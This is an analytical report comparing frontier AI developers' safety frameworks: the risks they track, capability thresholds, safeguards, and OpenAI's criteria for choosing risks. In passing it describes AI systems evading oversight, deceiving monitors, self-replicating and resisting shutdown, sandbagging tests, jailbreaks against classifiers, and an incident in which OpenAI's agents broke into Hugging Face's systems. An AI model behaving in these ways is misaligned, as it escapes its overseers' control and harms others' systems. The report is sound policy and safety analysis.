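# Which risks AI developers' safety frameworks prioritise, and how that limits voluntary commitments

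## What safety frameworks and voluntary codes are

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer says which severe risks it tracks, how it tests its models for them and what it will do about them. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These documents cover "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025.

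Most frameworks cover a few kinds of very large harm, such as those from chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over an AI system. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) sets the threshold for a catastrophe at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs, though it calls this figure somewhat arbitrary. Companies usually address fraud and biased answers in other rules, such as their usage policies for customers.

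A voluntary code, or code of practice, is a shared set of commitments that several companies may sign. Codes for frontier AI include much of what a framework already contains, so a company that signs one is often promising others what it had already committed to in its own framework.

### The four steps

Under a safety framework, a company names a risk, sets a capability threshold for it, tests its models against that threshold, and then either applies safeguards or holds the model back. Several frameworks, for example, name the risk that an AI model will help someone with modest training make a known biological weapon.

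The company starts with a risk category, a class of severe harm such as biological weapons or cyber offence. A category is too broad to test, so the company also describes a threat model, a plausible route from the AI system to the harm. For biological weapons, the threat model is that someone with a science degree and bad intentions lacks the practical knowledge to produce and spread a dangerous agent, and a chatbot that gives patient, expert answers might supply it.

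A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, 2026, a model crosses one such threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a basic background. The nearest equivalent in version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the "High" level for biological and chemical capabilities. A model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what they could do with the tools of 2021.

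Both thresholds depend on uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it, and the size of the uplift depends on the baseline. If a company compared each new model with everything already on the market, including rival chatbots, a model only as helpful as its competitors would show no uplift, even if all of them together had made the weapon much easier to build. OpenAI counts that earlier help by fixing its baseline at 2021. Anthropic does something similar for its separate threshold on novel weapons, where the comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

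The next step is testing. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of early 2025, METR describes three kinds of evidence: uplift trials, which measured how much access to the model helped novices; tests of whether the model could automate parts of the work of acquiring a pathogen; and scores on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions. A low score may understate what a model can do if the test is careless. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its evaluations left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as sampling many answers and keeping the best one.

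Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgment, because no single score settles it and words like "significantly" and "meaningful" are open to interpretation. Since October 2024 Anthropic has relied on an overall argument about where a model stands rather than on tests fixed in advance. Outsiders can look at the same evidence and reach a different conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automated AI research. Five days later, in a stock-market filing quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. It said it based this on what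 it expected of future models.

Once a company decides that a model has crossed a threshold, its framework commits it to safeguards that lower the risk, such as blocking harmful requests, limiting access or securing the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copied them could run the model without the company's filters. For the biological threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections. The core of these is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous material. Vetted users, such as vaccine laboratories, can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks, which are requests phrased to get past the filters.

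These defences also need testing. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company built an automated system to find jailbreaks and compared it with the bounty programmes it ran on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. The goal was for the system to match or beat the paid outsiders' combined findings, and by Anthropic's own assessment it did.

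Residual risk is what Anthropic calls "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations". It is never zero. Anthropic expects to keep jailbreaks and theft from making catastrophic misuse significantly more likely, but does not guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting. There is no agreed level of acceptable residual risk, and *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* points out that each developer sets its own. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, normally make the final decision, and the company must explain publicly why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risks.

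A company may usually release a model above a threshold once its safeguards are good enough, because the threshold describes what the model can do before safeguards. OpenAI adds a further level, "Critical", at which it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, names Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cyber capabilities and sets out the stronger safeguards under which the company would release it.

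Companies do sometimes hold back, though. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks that summer and delayed its largest planned training run for longer. It did so because of early evidence about Astra and a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company was also holding back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Voluntary commitments can therefore lead a company to accept real delays, but OpenAI itself decided when to stop and when to start again.

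### Where the frameworks came from

METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework on September 19 of that year. In that framework, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic defined levels of capability, attached required safeguards to each, and committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks of their own.

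The resulting documents vary, and having one does not necessarily commit a company to halting a release or development. In METR's December 2025 comparison, all twelve included some deployment safeguards, but only nine used capability thresholds. Nine stated conditions for halting a release, and eight stated conditions for halting development.

### Three kinds of promise

Promises about AI risk also differ in who can change them and in what follows when a company breaks one.

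A company can change its own safety policy without the agreement of anyone outside it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body that the company set up. Anthropic commits to publishing the new text by the day it takes effect and recording what changed. Its policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026.

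Many of those revisions were small, but Anthropic made a substantial one in February 2026. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk below acceptable levels. Since version 3.0, the company has separated its own plans from a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections may set the pace. OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company, which had earlier ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, would now consider releasing even a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar. Whether or not their reasoning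 is sound, both companies rewrote their own promises to add competitor clauses, which make a company's safeguards or pauses depend on what its rivals do.

The consequences of breaking such a policy are mostly internal. Anthropic has a channel for staff to report violations, tells its board about serious ones and "may" tell the public. It also commissions an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed its own procedures. The lapses it disclosed in 2024 were minor. For example, one round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic responded by extending the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. That may well have been the right decision, but a company bound by an outside rule could not have changed the deadline on its own.

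When several companies sign a pledge or code, none of them can rewrite it alone. A company can still decline to sign, interpret the text loosely, or fail to do what it promised. In December 2025, METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, showed six signatories of the Seoul pledge with no published framework. Such companies risk mainly embarrassment. Companies also choose whether to sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the EU Code"), but it is firmer because a statute, the EU's AI Act, backs it.

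A statute binds the companies it covers whether or not they agree to it. Only a legislature can change it, and the state can enforce it. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. The developer still drafts the framework, so what it writes becomes a legal duty, which gives a cautious company a reason to word it carefully. Anthropic reserves its Responsible Scaling Policy for what it calls "the catastrophic risks we prioritize most" and addresses legal requirements that go further in separate compliance frameworks.

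So far, companies' own safety frameworks have largely shaped shared codes and laws, rather than the other way round. GovAI notes that these frameworks served as a foundation for Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Companies had drawn up their own lists of risks before anyone asked them to sign or obey a common one. This raises the question of whether a company's own policy also limits which codes it will accept.

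A company that already tracks the risk of biological weapons would have to do little more to follow a code on them, because it already has the threshold, the tests and the classifiers. For a risk it does not track, it would have to build all of these from nothing, and perhaps delay a product over a harm that its managers never ranked among the worst. If this reasoning is right, companies sign firm commitments on risks they had already decided to address, and vague commitments or none on other risks.

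But OpenAI's documents only partly fit that view. Its Preparedness Framework has three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses the EU's term "systemic risk", sets out risk tiers for four such risks. Two of them, harmful manipulation and loss of control, are not tracked categories in the Preparedness Framework. Outside rules may have led OpenAI to cover more risks than it would have chosen to alone. But the two additions may carry lighter duties than the risks it chose itself, in which case its own priorities would still limit its commitments.

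## Which risks each framework covers

Nearly every company with a safety framework uses it to cover biological weapons and cyberattacks. Companies agree much less about whether to cover loss of control, and very few cover manipulation. The table below compares the safety frameworks that nine companies wrote for themselves, leaving out compliance frameworks such as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. For OpenAI, it uses the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) describes as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

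The table separates two ways a company can cover a risk. "Threshold" means the company sets a capability threshold and states what it will do when a model crosses it, as OpenAI does for cyberattacks. "Named" means the company lists the risk without setting a threshold, as OpenAI does for nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI plans to study these risks further and may strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government, but it has no "High" or "Critical" level for them. "Absent" means the company has done neither.

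The grades for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind come from the companies' own documents, including version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy was still the newest in METR's online index, *Published company policies*, in November 2026. For the other six companies, the grades follow METR's December 2025 comparison, which lists risks for each framework but gives no version dates for these six. "Not listed" means that a risk is not on METR's list for that framework. The framework may still cover the risk, because the lists are brief and the company may have revised its framework since.

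| Company | Version | Biological and chemical | Radiological and nuclear | Cyber | Automated AI research | Loss of control | Manipulation | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 8, 2026 | Threshold | Absent | Absent | Threshold | Threshold | Absent | Named: automated research in other fields |
| OpenAI | 2, April 15, 2025 | Threshold | Named | Threshold | Threshold | Named | Absent | Named: models that underperform on tests |
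| Google DeepMind | 3.1, April 17, 2026 | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold (exploratory) | Absent |
| Meta | As of December 2025 | Threshold | Not listed | Threshold | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| xAI | As of December 2025 | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Not listed | Threshold | Not listed | Not listed |
| Microsoft | As of December 2025 | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Not listed | Not listed | Threshold: other advanced autonomy |
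| Amazon | As of December 2025 | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Nvidia | As of December 2025 | Named | Named | Named | Not listed | Not listed | Named | Named: unlawful discrimination at scale |
| Cohere | As of December 2025 | Not listed | Not listed | Named (malware) | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Named: child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination, insecure code |

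### Where the companies agree and where they split

Seven of the nine companies have a threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Nvidia names these weapons as a risk but sets no threshold for them, and Cohere lists only more ordinary harms, such as malware and illegal discrimination. METR notes that Cohere and Nvidia both emphasise the risks of particular uses rather than focusing only on catastrophes.

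OpenAI puts biological and chemical threats in one category and promises safeguards against both. But it prioritises biological tests, on the grounds that a biological attack could do more damage, and uses the results as indicators for the whole category. A model that was unusually good at chemistry but mediocre at biology might therefore get a lower risk rating than it should.

Companies agree almost as much on cyberattacks, which eight of the nine name and six set a threshold for. The exception this time is Anthropic. The threshold table in version 3.4 of its policy has four rows, none of them for cyberattacks: known chemical or biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. METR had listed "Cyber Operations" among the risks covered by version 2.2, so Anthropic's list has since become narrower.

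Anthropic's policy covers cyberattacks indirectly. Once a model crosses the threshold for automated research, Anthropic recommends that its developer make a strong argument that the model will not make any user, even one backed by a powerful state, significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Such harm would include a catastrophic cyberattack. Anthropic has declared that it reached this threshold, so the recommendation now applies to its own models, but it is one of those that Anthropic does not promise to follow if other developers do not. A model could also become very good at hacking well before it reached the automated research threshold, and it would not then cross any threshold in Anthropic's table. At OpenAI, by contrast, hacking ability alone was enough to put Astra at the highest level.

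The companies treat nuclear and radiological weapons less consistently. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI group them with biological and chemical weapons under the heading CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Anthropic did too in version 2.2 of its framework, but the weapons thresholds in version 3.4 mention only chemical and biological weapons. A threshold for CBRN as a group is weak evidence that a company tests seriously for all four. Much of the relevant nuclear information is secret, and OpenAI cites the difficulty of handling classified material in its entry on the subject.

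Five companies have a threshold for automated AI research: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon. Three have one for loss of control: Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The two categories overlap more than the table shows. OpenAI tracks self-improvement partly because very fast AI progress could outpace its ability to keep control of the system. Microsoft includes AI research in a wider category called "advanced autonomy", which probably also covers some routes to loss of control. So a company without a threshold for loss of control may still track some of the abilities that would make it possible.

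OpenAI's first framework, for example, had a category called "Model Autonomy". Version 2 made one part of it, self-improvement, a tracked category with thresholds. It moved two other parts, long-range autonomy and autonomous replication, to a list of "research categories", which have no thresholds. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack over many steps without human direction. Autonomous replication means that a model can copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire the resources to keep running. The list also includes the ability to undermine safeguards, for instance by deceiving the people or systems that monitor the model.

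A research category can still have practical consequences. If a model reaches High or Critical in any tracked category, OpenAI requires a report on its safeguards against misalignment, the risk that the model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A High rating for cyber capabilities therefore triggers work on loss of control too. This makes the difference between OpenAI's "named" and another company's "threshold" smaller for loss of control than the labels suggest. OpenAI has no comparable trigger for nuclear weapons, so the labels reflect a real difference there.

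Manipulation is the risk that companies most often leave out. Of the nine companies, only Google DeepMind has a threshold for it, and the company calls both the threshold and its assessment of the risk exploratory. Nvidia names persuasion and manipulation as risks but sets no threshold. OpenAI had a threshold for persuasion in its first framework and removed it in version 2. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi quotes and rejects the company's explanation that these risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion".

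Google DeepMind thus has the broadest framework in the table, with a threshold in every column except "other".

### What a threshold commits a company to

Companies that set a threshold for the same risk may promise very different things. If a model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for biological and chemical threats, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Meta commits to stopping development only if a model reaches its critical threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. A model meets that threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a danger that other tools already made possible might not qualify.

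Other frameworks use looser wording. Amazon promises "appropriate safeguards" for a model that crosses a threshold. Microsoft rates each tracked capability as low, medium, high or critical, and uses the rating to inform decisions about safeguards. xAI describes thresholds that it "may utilize". METR's summary presents these for two broad categories, malicious use and loss of control, so the grades in xAI's row may not reflect a separate threshold for each kind of weapon.

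When a model reaches a threshold for misuse, Google DeepMind must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model to outsiders, but not before using it internally or developing it further. For automated research, the requirement also covers high-risk internal uses, since a model that speeds up AI development could do harm without leaving the company.

A company may also make firmer commitments on some risks than on others. For known biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections in place. For misaligned AI systems, it promises to describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall level of risk in published Risk Reports. It also recommends that developers make a strong case that their systems will not commit catastrophic sabotage, and it expects to do this itself but does not guarantee it.

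Google makes a similar distinction between two kinds of threshold. A "critical capability level" marks the point where a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. Version 3.1 of its framework added "tracked capability levels", which mark significant but less severe risks. Google's loss-of-control threshold is a tracked level. A model reaches it when its understanding of its own situation and its ability to evade basic oversight are strong enough that the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google DeepMind then assesses the risk periodically and adds safeguards if it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable. For a model at a critical level, it also requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable.

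Although Anthropic and Google DeepMind both have a threshold for loss of control, their firm commitments when a model crosses it are mostly to carry out assessments. An assessment can uncover a problem and lead to action, but a commitment to assess leaves the companies freer to decide what to do than a commitment to maintain particular protections or halt development would.

Google DeepMind's security recommendations for its model weights also indicate its priorities. It recommends the same level of security for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, meant to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. It recommends stronger security for automated AI research, because someone who stole a model capable of this could use it to develop still more dangerous ones. It recommends the strongest level for a model that could fully automate the work of any of the company's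 teams improving AI, and says the whole field must adopt the same standard for such models.

Google DeepMind requires the same kind of review before releasing a highly manipulative model as it does for one that could help with a cyberattack. This partly contradicts the idea that companies make only vague promises about less familiar risks. The promise is formally strong, but it may not last in its present form, because Google DeepMind warns that it may change the manipulation threshold substantially as research develops.

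### The wider group of companies

METR's comparison covers twelve frameworks, including three not in the table, from the coding-model developer Magic, the South Korean internet company Naver, and the Emirati technology group G42. These three do not change the pattern much. By METR's lists, eleven of the twelve companies included biological weapons and eleven included some form of cyber misuse, counting Cohere's entry on malware. Six included automated AI research, and only Google DeepMind and Nvidia included manipulation.

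Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both revised their frameworks since METR made this comparison. Anthropic's revision lowers the number of companies covering cyber risks from eleven to ten, if only risks that a company lists separately are counted. Google DeepMind's revision keeps the same main risks.

METR also checked which companies describe the procedures that make a threshold useful. Seven of the twelve say they intend to bring out a model's full abilities during testing. xAI and Magic have thresholds but are not among the seven. Nine companies state when or how often they test, and xAI is not one of them. Amazon and xAI give conditions for halting a release but not for halting development.

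Eleven of the twelve companies, all but Naver, describe how they will protect model weights from theft. All twelve say something about accountability and how they will update their policies. These counts are based on the text of the frameworks, so they don't show whether a company has done what it describes, or how well.

Twenty companies had joined the Seoul commitments, sixteen originally and four later. At least eight of them were missing from METR's comparison, and six had no framework on METR's running list. On either count, a substantial minority had not published the framework they promised.

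### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

Of the three entries in the table with a known date, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the oldest, and on August 18, 2026, the company announced that it was rewriting it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company thought the framework, most of which dates to December 2023, no longer fit the systems it was building. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* adds that OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing thresholds first set out in the framework. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes the company more mildly as "looking to evolve" the framework, so the extent of the change is unclear.

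In version 2, OpenAI set out safeguards for the High level, but for the Critical level it promised only to halt further development until it worked out what safeguards would be enough. This weakness became pressing when Astra approached the Critical level for cyber. In August the company paused its internal work on Astra until that work met stricter security controls, and the safeguards for release followed in September.

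Version 2 was still the latest known version in November 2026, and OpenAI still used its levels. On November 5, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the company rated this model Critical and had rated the previous model in that line High.

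OpenAI has announced new safety practices in separate posts. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI adds that it is "working on a framework to codify these practices". By November 18, it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. It had also decided that frontier models should train without live internet access.

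OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring. Constantin describes a system that checks every token (a small piece of text) a model processes and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds about 20% to the computing required. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires the new monitoring for reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as Sol, another of its models.

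Most of these measures address loss of control. Version 2 has no threshold for that risk, so the grade of "named" understates what OpenAI now does about it. The measures apparently owe more to the incident at Hugging Face than to the framework, and it is still unclear whether OpenAI will turn them into a threshold with a fixed response. OpenAI uses Sol, an earlier model, as the cut-off for monitoring, but outsiders cannot tell from that comparison which dangerous abilities would call for stronger measures.

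The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, saying that the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (ETV Bharat, 2026) includes the same denial and notes that Johannes Heidecke, a safety leader, had recently left the company.

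In both accounts, senior staff within existing teams are responsible for particular risks. Constantin objects that no single team now has a view of all the risks, though a common head of safety could partly make up for that. The three areas in OpenAI's statement are the three tracked categories of version 2. The spokesperson did not mention anyone in charge of nuclear weapons, autonomous replication or the other research categories, although OpenAI may have assigned people to them without announcing it.

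## How companies decide which risks to include

OpenAI chose its three tracked categories using a written test, which it published in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework (April 2025). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that early choices like this one determine which harms a company emphasises, whom it consults and how much risk it will accept. The paper also notes that the technology changes too fast for a stable scientific consensus to form, so a company has little settled science to guide its choice.

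### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability if it creates a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI leads to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
3. Severe: at least one plausible threat model in the area ends in severe harm, for which OpenAI sets a minimum size.
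4. Net new: without frontier AI, using tools like those of 2021, nobody could cause the same outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or there is no feasible way to remedy it.

OpenAI counts a risk as plausible if the company can describe how the harm could occur, and none of its criteria concerns how likely that harm is. A very unlikely catastrophe can therefore qualify, while smaller harms are excluded even if they are common.

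A risk can meet the "net new" criterion even if the weapon involved already exists. Governments made nerve agents long before 2021, but a novice making one with a chatbot's help would be a new outcome because the attacker is different.

A harm meets the last criterion if it is sudden or if nobody could reverse it. OpenAI includes AI self-improvement partly because it considers that risk "potentially irremediable". A slow harm that governments or companies could still remedy does not meet the criterion, however large it is.

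OpenAI drew partly on Meta's framework when it wrote these criteria, and it applies them with some discretion. They are part of a wider process it calls a "holistic risk assessment", which also considers legal requirements and the views of outside experts, the US government and industry bodies. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, approves the threat models. The rewrite OpenAI announced in August 2026 may change the criteria.

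### How large a harm has to be

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The company says it set the threshold this high so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size.

OpenAI's compliance framework, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, sets a much lower threshold, taken from California's Senate Bill 53. It covers any foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. OpenAI acknowledges that its two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently.

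Anthropic declines to define "catastrophic risk" with a number. It says it uses the term in its plain meaning, and gives existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. The closest it comes to a figure is its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19.

Suppose criminals use an AI model to shut down a regional power grid during a cold spell, killing 200 people and causing $5 billion in damage. The table below shows whether this attack would be large enough to count. It includes the UK government's definition of a catastrophic event, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) cites as a comparison.

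| Standard | People harmed | Economic damage | Would the attack count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compliance framework | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion | Yes |
| UK National Risk Register | More than 1,000 deaths | Tens of billions of pounds | No |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | No number | No number | Probably not |

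OpenAI still tracks the cyber capabilities behind such an attack, because a severity floor applies to the worst harm that a capability could plausibly cause, and OpenAI can foresee far worse cyberattacks. The floor matters more for dangers that could plausibly cause hundreds of deaths at worst, such as help with conventional explosives. These could exceed California's figure but fall well short of OpenAI's. A low floor doesn't guarantee that a danger will be included, since OpenAI's compliance framework has no category for conventional explosives either.

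The minimum harm thresholds also differ in how they treat repeated harm. The compliance framework's threshold applies to a single incident, so 100 criminal attacks that killed 30 people each would not reach it. The Preparedness Framework's definition has no single-incident rule, so the combined 3,000 deaths might count.

### Four risks put through the criteria

The next table applies OpenAI's five criteria to four risks. OpenAI has made decisions about only two of these risks. It tracks help with known biological threats, and it excludes persuasion, which would cover an election influence campaign. Verdicts that follow from those decisions have the company's name next to them. The rest are inferences from the wording of the criteria, and OpenAI might disagree with them.

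| Criterion | Help with a known pathogen | Election influence campaign | Biased hiring decisions at scale | Rapid job loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes (OpenAI) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable | Yes (OpenAI) | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Severe | Yes (OpenAI) | No (OpenAI) | Probably not | Possibly |
| Net new | Yes (OpenAI) | Arguable | Probably not | Possibly |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes (OpenAI) | Arguable | No | Probably not |
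| Result | Tracked (OpenAI) | Excluded (OpenAI) | Would fail | Would probably fail |

The criteria best suit risks such as a model helping someone cause harm with a known pathogen. The steps leading to mass death are easy to describe, and nobody can recall a pathogen after releasing it. Tests can also closely match those steps. OpenAI tests what a model knows about five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to the release, and whether it can directly use relevant tools, for instance to order materials online.

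An election influence campaign does not meet OpenAI's criteria for inclusion because the company decided that persuasion risks fall outside its definition of severe harm, which covers deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. A campaign that changed the result of an election might do great damage without causing much of any of these, at least at first. It is less clear whether a campaign meets the other criteria. Propagandists ran such campaigns before 2021, but AI could make them much cheaper, and cost is one of the factors that can make an outcome "net new". Researchers can test whether a model changes people's minds in conversation, but not whether it would change the result of an election.

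Biased hiring is easier to measure than either. Testers can give a model pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and compare its decisions. But the harm may affect millions of people and still fail at least two of the criteria. It is not new, since employers discriminated long before frontier AI, and it can be remedied, since employers can replace a biased tool and courts can order compensation.

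Rapid job loss is a harder case. If four million people each lost $50,000 a year in pay, the total would be $200 billion, which meets OpenAI's minimum, but it isn't clear whether lost wages count as "economic damage" when employers and customers gain from the same change. Tests can show which tasks a model can do, but employers decide whom to dismiss. The last criterion is probably the biggest obstacle, because job losses usually spread over months or years and governments can respond with benefits or retraining.

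AI self-improvement also fits the criteria imperfectly, yet OpenAI tracks it. The company describes the danger as a very fast rise in AI capabilities with "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences", which is a much less definite harm than an epidemic. OpenAI may well be right to track it, but a company equally worried about unemployment could probably use the same five criteria to justify tracking job loss. The criteria narrow the list, but companies still decide the close cases using their own judgment about what is most dangerous.

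### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members in June 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its taxonomy report describes how these companies choose risks for their frameworks. The report is good evidence of how the companies reason but weaker evidence that they reason well, because the Forum was describing its own members.

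According to the Frontier Model Forum, frameworks are most useful for risks with four features. The model must make the danger worse than existing tools do, the harm must be severe and large in scale, there must be a credible way for the harm to happen, and the harm must be sudden or hard to reverse. These features closely match four of OpenAI's criteria. The Forum puts the usual scale of economic damage at tens of billions of dollars, well below OpenAI's figure, and notes that developers have no standard definition.

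Another reason the Forum gives for a short list is that countries generally agree the listed risks are serious, and international laws and norms already cover some of these risks, whereas culture may shape how people see other AI risks. This makes it easier to agree on common rules. Choosing risks this way also favours dangers that governments already recognised, such as weapons of mass destruction.

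Companies use threat modelling, a method from cybersecurity and national security, to find the pathways to harm. Analysts may start with a disaster, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how AI could help someone cause it. Or they may start with what a model can do and ask how someone could misuse it. The Forum recommends combining the two approaches.

The analysts then narrow a broad danger to a specific scenario, such as a person with little training making a known chemical weapon. They work out which tasks this person would have to complete, which of the model's abilities would help and what other tools the person would need. They may consult specialists, run workshops and tabletop exercises, study the history of similar technologies or forecast when models will gain the necessary abilities. The company can then use the scenario to work out what to test for and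 where safeguards might work.

This method works best when there is an attacker. The Forum notes that AI frameworks focus more on deliberate misuse than risk management does in industries such as aviation, where accidents are the main concern. A scenario is much harder to write for biased hiring or job loss, where many employers make ordinary decisions and nobody intends a catastrophe. Companies may therefore overlook these harms before they apply a severity floor.

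The Forum claims that a consensus is emerging on three areas: CBRN weapons, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. The third covers AI systems that act against human intentions and systems that rapidly improve themselves. But the Forum's only evidence is that every member's framework included risks in at least two of the three. Meta's framework met that standard without covering autonomous behaviour, and Anthropic's current one meets it without a separate threshold for cyberattacks.

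The members also disagree on what makes a danger new. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, while Meta's comparison includes other frontier models. The Forum warns that a moving baseline like Meta's can allow "risk creep", a build-up of danger from many small increases. It also warns that a fixed baseline may hold a company to stricter limits than its competitors face.

### Should a risk have to be measurable?

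Measurability is the only one of OpenAI's five criteria that is not among the Forum's four features. Unlike the other four criteria, it depends on which tests exist as well as on the harm itself.

One objection to selecting risks by measurability is that it favours those that are easy to test over those that are likely or grave. OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons gives this some support, because the company does not track them, partly on the grounds that so much of the subject is classified. Secrecy makes the risk harder to assess without making a nuclear explosion any less deadly. OpenAI also cites physical barriers, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material, so measurability is only part of its reasoning.

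Anthropic has no list of criteria like OpenAI's, but ease of testing affects its choices too. Its threshold for automated research covers any field in which fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI. For now Anthropic evaluates only AI research, partly because this is "more tractable to assess" than the other fields. Its other reasons are that AI research probably suits the current strengths of AI systems and that faster AI research could quickly bring on the other threats.

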